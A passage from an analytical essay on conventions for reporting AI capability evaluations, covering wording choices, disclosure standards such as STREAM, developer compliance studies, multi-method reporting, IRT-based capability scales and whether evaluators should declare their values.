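Definitions decide who has to obey a rule. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities". A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to have those capabilities under EU law but is not a "frontier model" under SB 53.

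## Reporting conventions and what each achieves

No law specifies how a capability report must describe a test score or which test settings it must include. Researchers and public bodies have proposed conventions for both, mostly voluntary, and each makes reports more neutral in some senses but not in others.

### Replacing words

*De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (Inie, Zukerman and Bender, 2026) offers a method for finding and rewriting language that describes machines as human. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists the method's eight categories, which include words for thinking, emotion and communication, human job titles such as "tutor", and biological metaphors such as "consuming" data. The writer works out which category a word belongs to and applies the remedy for that category. If a sentence makes a machine the agent, the remedy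 is to name the person who acted, so "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". If it credits the machine with a skill, the remedy is to name a use, so chatbots are described as "good for" something instead of "good at" it.

The rewrite about students includes what the people did, which was missing from the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker. It also removes a claim, because "assisted" implies that the students benefited and "used" doesn't. That is an improvement if nobody measured the benefit, but if somebody did, the report should state the result separately.

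Replacing "good at" with "good for" is harder to defend. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) want writers to say who is using a model and for what, and to discuss "functionalities that serve our purposes" instead of capabilities. Naming the user is good advice, since the attacker and the accountant needed different verdicts on the same success rate. Downes (2026) thinks "good at" and "good for" differ little, and points out that people use human terms for pets, appliances and the weather without being fooled. But "good for" is less neutral here, because "the model is good at writing phishing emails" reports a skill, while "the model is good for writing phishing emails" sounds like a recommendation. "Functionalities that serve our purposes" is also a poor description of the abilities evaluators look for when nobody wanted the model to have them.

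Other replacements express a stance of their own. Inie, Zukerman and Bender would replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", and would write that a model "reflects" bias instead of "shows" bias. Someone who agrees with Cappelen and Dever that chatbots understand questions will find "probabilistic automation" as loaded as critics find "intelligence". "Reflects" makes a claim about what caused the bias, and that claim can be false. If 80% of the nurses in the training text are women and the model writes "she" for 99% of nurses, the model has made the bias worse. Glessmer openly takes a side, and plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

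Official vocabulary has moved the other way. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* discussed "AI systems". In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) expanded "SI" as "super intelligence" and used it for systems that malfunction or that people attack or misuse. Draft guidance from the same month is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The new term implies that the systems are highly intelligent before readers see any results, just as Bender and Inie's wording implies that the systems have no intelligence.

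The best rewrites favor neither side. "Automatic transcription", as a replacement for "speech recognition", means only that speech is turned into text, so both Bender and an enthusiast could accept it. Replacing words can therefore make a description more neutral in wording, and also between parties if the new word implies less than either side claims. It probably does less for neutrality in effect, since Hou and colleagues found that mental words hardly changed readers' opinions.

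Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were common and becoming more so. They identified five assumptions behind these terms, including that models must reason in natural language and that benchmarks made for people are the right tests for models. They accept that such assumptions are often useful but think they may keep researchers from trying alternatives. If they are right, renaming an exam for humans "text-output assessment" fixes very little, because the evaluator is still assuming that the exam is the right test for a model.

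### Disclosing choices

A developer can also keep its vocabulary and state what it did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers, after consulting 23 experts. Among other things, a report should state:

- which danger the test is relevant to, and which results would rule the capability in or out
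- the number of questions, an example of one, and how graders marked the answers
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation used
- the uncertainty in the scores and the number of runs
- who the human participants were, and how testers recruited and motivated them
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement instead.

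Stating in advance which results would count is the most useful of these conventions for neutrality in grounds. The developer still has to make a judgement about errors, but makes it before knowing which answer would be convenient. This would also have addressed Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic never gave the number that would have changed its ruling on Mythos 5.2.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* also maps what an evaluation contains. It separates the identity of the system, such as its name and version, from its operational context, such as its tools and computing budget. A reader could then see at once that Opus 4.6's two speedup scores came from one model in two contexts. The framework is described as "descriptive rather than normative" because it adopts terms the field already uses, but those terms already imply judgements. The framework lists deception as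 a capability to test, alongside mathematical and legal reasoning, so an evaluator could complete every part of it without resolving the dispute about "deceives".

Ten members, including the American and British institutes, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *Best Practice* (2026) appeared in July. It asks evaluators to decide before testing why they are doing it and what they are measuring, and to acknowledge what they leave out. If they adjust the prompts as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also tells them to consider the business or policy aims behind a test, and gives hiring software as an example. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong:

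| | Selected | Strong applicants selected | Share of the strong who were selected (recall) | Share of those selected who were strong (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 30 | 18 | 90% | 60% |
| Tool B | 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% |

Tool A is better for an employer who most wants to avoid losing good candidates, and Tool B is better for one who most wants to avoid wasted interviews. An evaluator who reports only one of the two measures favors one employer's priorities over the other's. Guidance writers are more honest when they acknowledge this choice than when they claim that the right metric follows from the data.

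*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), covers the interpretation of results, which the International Network's document excludes. ISED wants evaluators to state their intent, methods, settings, limitations and conflicts of interest, and almost always to give confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

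### How well developers comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's creators, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were partly met by at least one report. No report met the remaining seven. None printed an example question, described the elicitation in full or specified what would prove its conclusions wrong.

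The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures show what developers disclosed by habit, not whether they would follow a standard. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

Scoring the reports also took judgement, because a standard for disclosure has borderline cases too. Two of the three analysts usually assessed each test separately, and all three then discussed any disagreements. They settled the few they couldn't resolve by majority vote, as the pathologists did with the rat livers in Douglas's example.

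The wider record looks worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none. Many results came from leaderboards and databases, so developers may have published some of the missing details elsewhere, but a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard won't find the settings beside it.

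Disclosure mainly improves neutrality between parties. An investor and a campaigner who disagree about what "78%" shows can still agree on what happened under the listed settings. Disclosure also makes poor selection easier to notice, but doesn't correct it. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the judgements about risk, so a developer could satisfy all 28 criteria for a test that misses the real danger.

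Detailed reporting also has drawbacks. Evaluators who publish their questions risk contaminating the test, and ISED warns that a full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would be a manual for attackers. A busy reader may not finish a report that answers 28 questions about each test. Reuel and colleagues deal with this by offering one view of the record for researchers and another for officials, though someone still has to decide which facts officials need. Researchers see a list of missing settings, while officials see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

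### Reporting under several choices

Instead of defending one choice of method, an evaluator can publish the result under each reasonable one. Reed and colleagues give an example in which this would have mattered. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators, SecureBio, later recommended a harder format in which it must find all the correct answers:

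| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Find every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

Reporting only the top row suggests that OpenAI's newer model had gained no skill in troubleshooting virology, but including both rows shows a gain of nine points. Reed and colleagues suspect that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling.

Adding human scores for comparison can mislead if the humans and the model were tested under different conditions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its six chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues added them, and the model scored higher than human experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder format than Gemini had. Reed and colleagues disclose this beneath their chart, where a hurried reader may miss it.

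The number of results also grows fast. With three human baselines, two limits on attempts, two answer formats and three rules for exploits, the invented model would have 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 results. Psychologists call analysing data in every reasonable way a multiverse analysis, and they too have to decide which analyses are reasonable. A developer could disclose every result and still make one alarming figure easy to miss among 35 comforting ones.

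Evaluators can treat verdicts the same way, by stating what would have to be true for each one to follow. Turning round the earlier rule for weighing a false reassurance, M, against a false alarm, F, gives the ratio at which the verdict changes:

M / F = (1 − *p*) / *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model has reached the level. If the invented model's 100 problems are a random sample, and every success rate was equally plausible before the test, its score of 78 means there is about a 28% chance that its true rate is 80% or more, so the ratio is 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. The evaluator can write that anyone who considers a missing safeguard more than 2.6 times as bad as a needless one should treat the model as having reached the level.

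That sentence is nearly neutral in grounds, because it gives the verdict for every ratio and lets readers choose their own ratio. Betz's advice to hedge has a similar aim, but this sentence gives an official more information than "we cannot rule it out." But it is only as reliable as the 28% figure, and nobody has a figure that precise for questions such as whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

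### Scales without a human yardstick

Human baselines cause so much trouble that some researchers compare models using only their test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a version of item response theory, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Expected scores then follow the capability curve from the first section, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. With a slope of 1, a model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

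The method can compare models that never took the same test. Take three invented models:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

If the difficulty of the easy benchmark is set at 0, the old model is at 0 and the middle model is at 2. The middle model is one unit below the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is at 3. The new model is one unit above the hard benchmark, at 4. In practice, a computer finds the numbers that best fit hundreds of scores at once.

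Epoch's capability scale doesn't require a choice between graduates and specialists as the comparison, and enthusiasts and sceptics can both check the calculations. But its units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and could equally have chosen 1 and 2.

The result still depends on the choice of benchmarks, as it does with Spearman's *g*. An error in one model's score can also affect another model's estimate. Suppose the middle model had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, not 88%. Its true capability is then 1, the hard benchmark is at 2, and the new model's estimate falls from 4 to 3, although its answers haven't changed. Using many overlapping benchmarks reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if developers train on all the popular ones.

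NIST's statisticians apply related methods to the questions within a benchmark. According to NIST's *New Report*, common ways of reporting results rely on unstated assumptions and mix up different notions of performance, such as the score on a benchmark's particular questions and the expected score on similar ones. Using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST estimated how hard each question was and measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods could. Better statistics can show how far a score extends to similar questions, but they can't show whether the questions were worth asking.

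Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure difficulty by what a task requires instead of by how models score on it. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as how much attention or specialised knowledge a question requires, and a language model rated more than 16,000 questions on each. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Since the ratings don't depend on which models took the test, adding a new model can't change an older model's result. The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. For example, a benchmark of civil service exam questions, intended to test logical reasoning, also required a good deal of knowledge.

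A profile of 18 abilities gives readers more information than a single index number, and it lets a bank and a hospital look at different scales. But someone chose those 18 abilities, and a person who cared most about kindness or good taste would have chosen others. The profile also still measures AI partly against humans, because its rubrics for knowledge refer to stages of education.

### Dividing the work

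Some conventions divide responsibilities. In the division suggested by the comparison with speed limits, a board or regulator decides how much danger and uncertainty is acceptable, and evaluators only measure. This serves neutrality in grounds, and outsiders could check both parts. The International Network's decision to cover measurement and leave out interpretation fits this arrangement.

Evaluators still choose the tasks, so the arrangement does little to make task selection neutral unless other people also test the model. But Reuel and colleagues found only one source for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. That source was often an outsider, and developers were the only source for about 15% of results on agent benchmarks and under 1% on safety benchmarks. Of 181 cases where several organisations had published comparable scores, just over half had scores that differed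 by more than the 5% that Reuel and colleagues allowed, which a reader who saw only one score would not have known.

Outside evaluators also have interests. A consultancy may want more work from the developer, and a campaign group may test only for dangers. ISED therefore asks every evaluator to disclose its relationship with the company whose model it tests. A figure agreed on by two reviewers with opposing interests is better evidence of neutrality between parties than a figure from one reviewer who claims to have none. Reed and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

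An outside reviewer can also spot wording that insiders have stopped noticing, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. But review takes time and access, and a company that releases models every few weeks may be unwilling to wait.

### Should evaluators declare their values?

If values will influence a report anyway, perhaps the evaluators should say which ones. Daniel McKaughan and Kevin Elliott argued in 2013 that scientists should let their audience "backtrack", meaning work back from the scientist's framing to the evidence and then consider other framings. Readers who know that a developer counts missed dangers as ten times worse than false alarms can backtrack from "we cannot rule it out", but without that information they can only trust or distrust the phrase.

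The philosopher Stephen John gave an argument against such openness in 2018. It runs roughly like this:

1. Most people can't check scientific claims, so they judge whether scientists seem to be following the rules of good science.
2. Many people have a false idea of those rules, and expect no disagreements, judgement calls or values.
3. Openness shows them what scientists really do, which breaks the imagined rules.
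4. So people may stop trusting scientists who deserve their trust.

John's example is the 2009 release of private emails between climate scientists. Critics presented ordinary discussions of data handling as evidence of fraud, and the scientists lost trust even though their conclusions were sound. Something similar could happen to an evaluator who disclosed that graders had voted on borderline answers.

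There is some experimental support for this from a 2017 study by Elliott, McCright and colleagues, in which Americans read a scientist's statements about the risks of the chemical BPA. The results suggested that acknowledging values could make the scientist less credible, but the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. A safety campaigner who reports that a model is harmless may therefore gain credibility by disclosing their campaigning.

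John's argument works best where trust is already warranted, but whether AI developers warrant it is often disputed. They profit from the systems they assess. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Less openness would have preserved misplaced trust in both companies. METR's review of Opus 4.6 is a milder example of why disclosure matters, because METR found that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but that the published evidence didn't support it.

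The argument does show that the *kind* of openness matters. Readers can see how the author's values affected the result from a statement such as "We add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%", and those who find 10% absurd can redo the calculation with a different threshold. "We care deeply about safety" encourages them to like or dislike the author but doesn't help them interpret the scores. Declaring choices in the first way lets people with different values use the report, although it still isn't free of values.

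### The invented example, rewritten

The developer in the invented example could have announced that its model scored 78% on "Expert Scientific Reasoning" and was below the safeguard level. With a few more invented details, a short report that follows the best of these conventions might read:

> The model solved 78 of 100 science problems on the first attempt, without web search or other tools. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved 91 at least once. Every problem had one answer that a marker could check. Twenty graduates, given an hour and no tools, averaged 65. Four of them gave up almost at once, and the other 16 averaged 80. Specialists, with one attempt at each problem, averaged 85. If these problems are a random sample of their kind, the 95% interval for the model's first-attempt success rate is 69% to 85%. Before the test, the developer decided to add safeguards at a score of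 80 but did not specify the number of attempts. The model reached that score with ten attempts but not with one. Based on first attempts, there is about a 28% chance that its true success rate is 80% or more, so anyone who considers a missing safeguard more than 2.6 times as bad as a needless one should want the safeguards. The test did not cover designing experiments, laboratory work or questions without an agreed answer. The developer wrote and ran the test and would pay for the safeguards. No outsider has repeated the test.

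The wording contains no praise or blame, and an investor and a campaigner could both accept every sentence. Several value choices remain:

- The developer tested how well the model solves problems, and not, for example, how often it admits that it doesn't know.
- It gave results for one attempt and for ten. An attacker might make a thousand.
- It compared the model with graduates and specialists, but a school might want a comparison with its own teachers.
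- It set the safeguard level at 80, and someone had to decide that this much skill was too much to release without safeguards.
- The ratio of 2.6 treats all missing safeguards as equally bad, whether the true success rate is 80% or 99%.
- The list of things the test did not cover names three omissions out of an unlimited number.
- The report opens with 78 solved. It could have opened with 22 failed, and a journalist who needs a headline will probably read no further than the first sentence.
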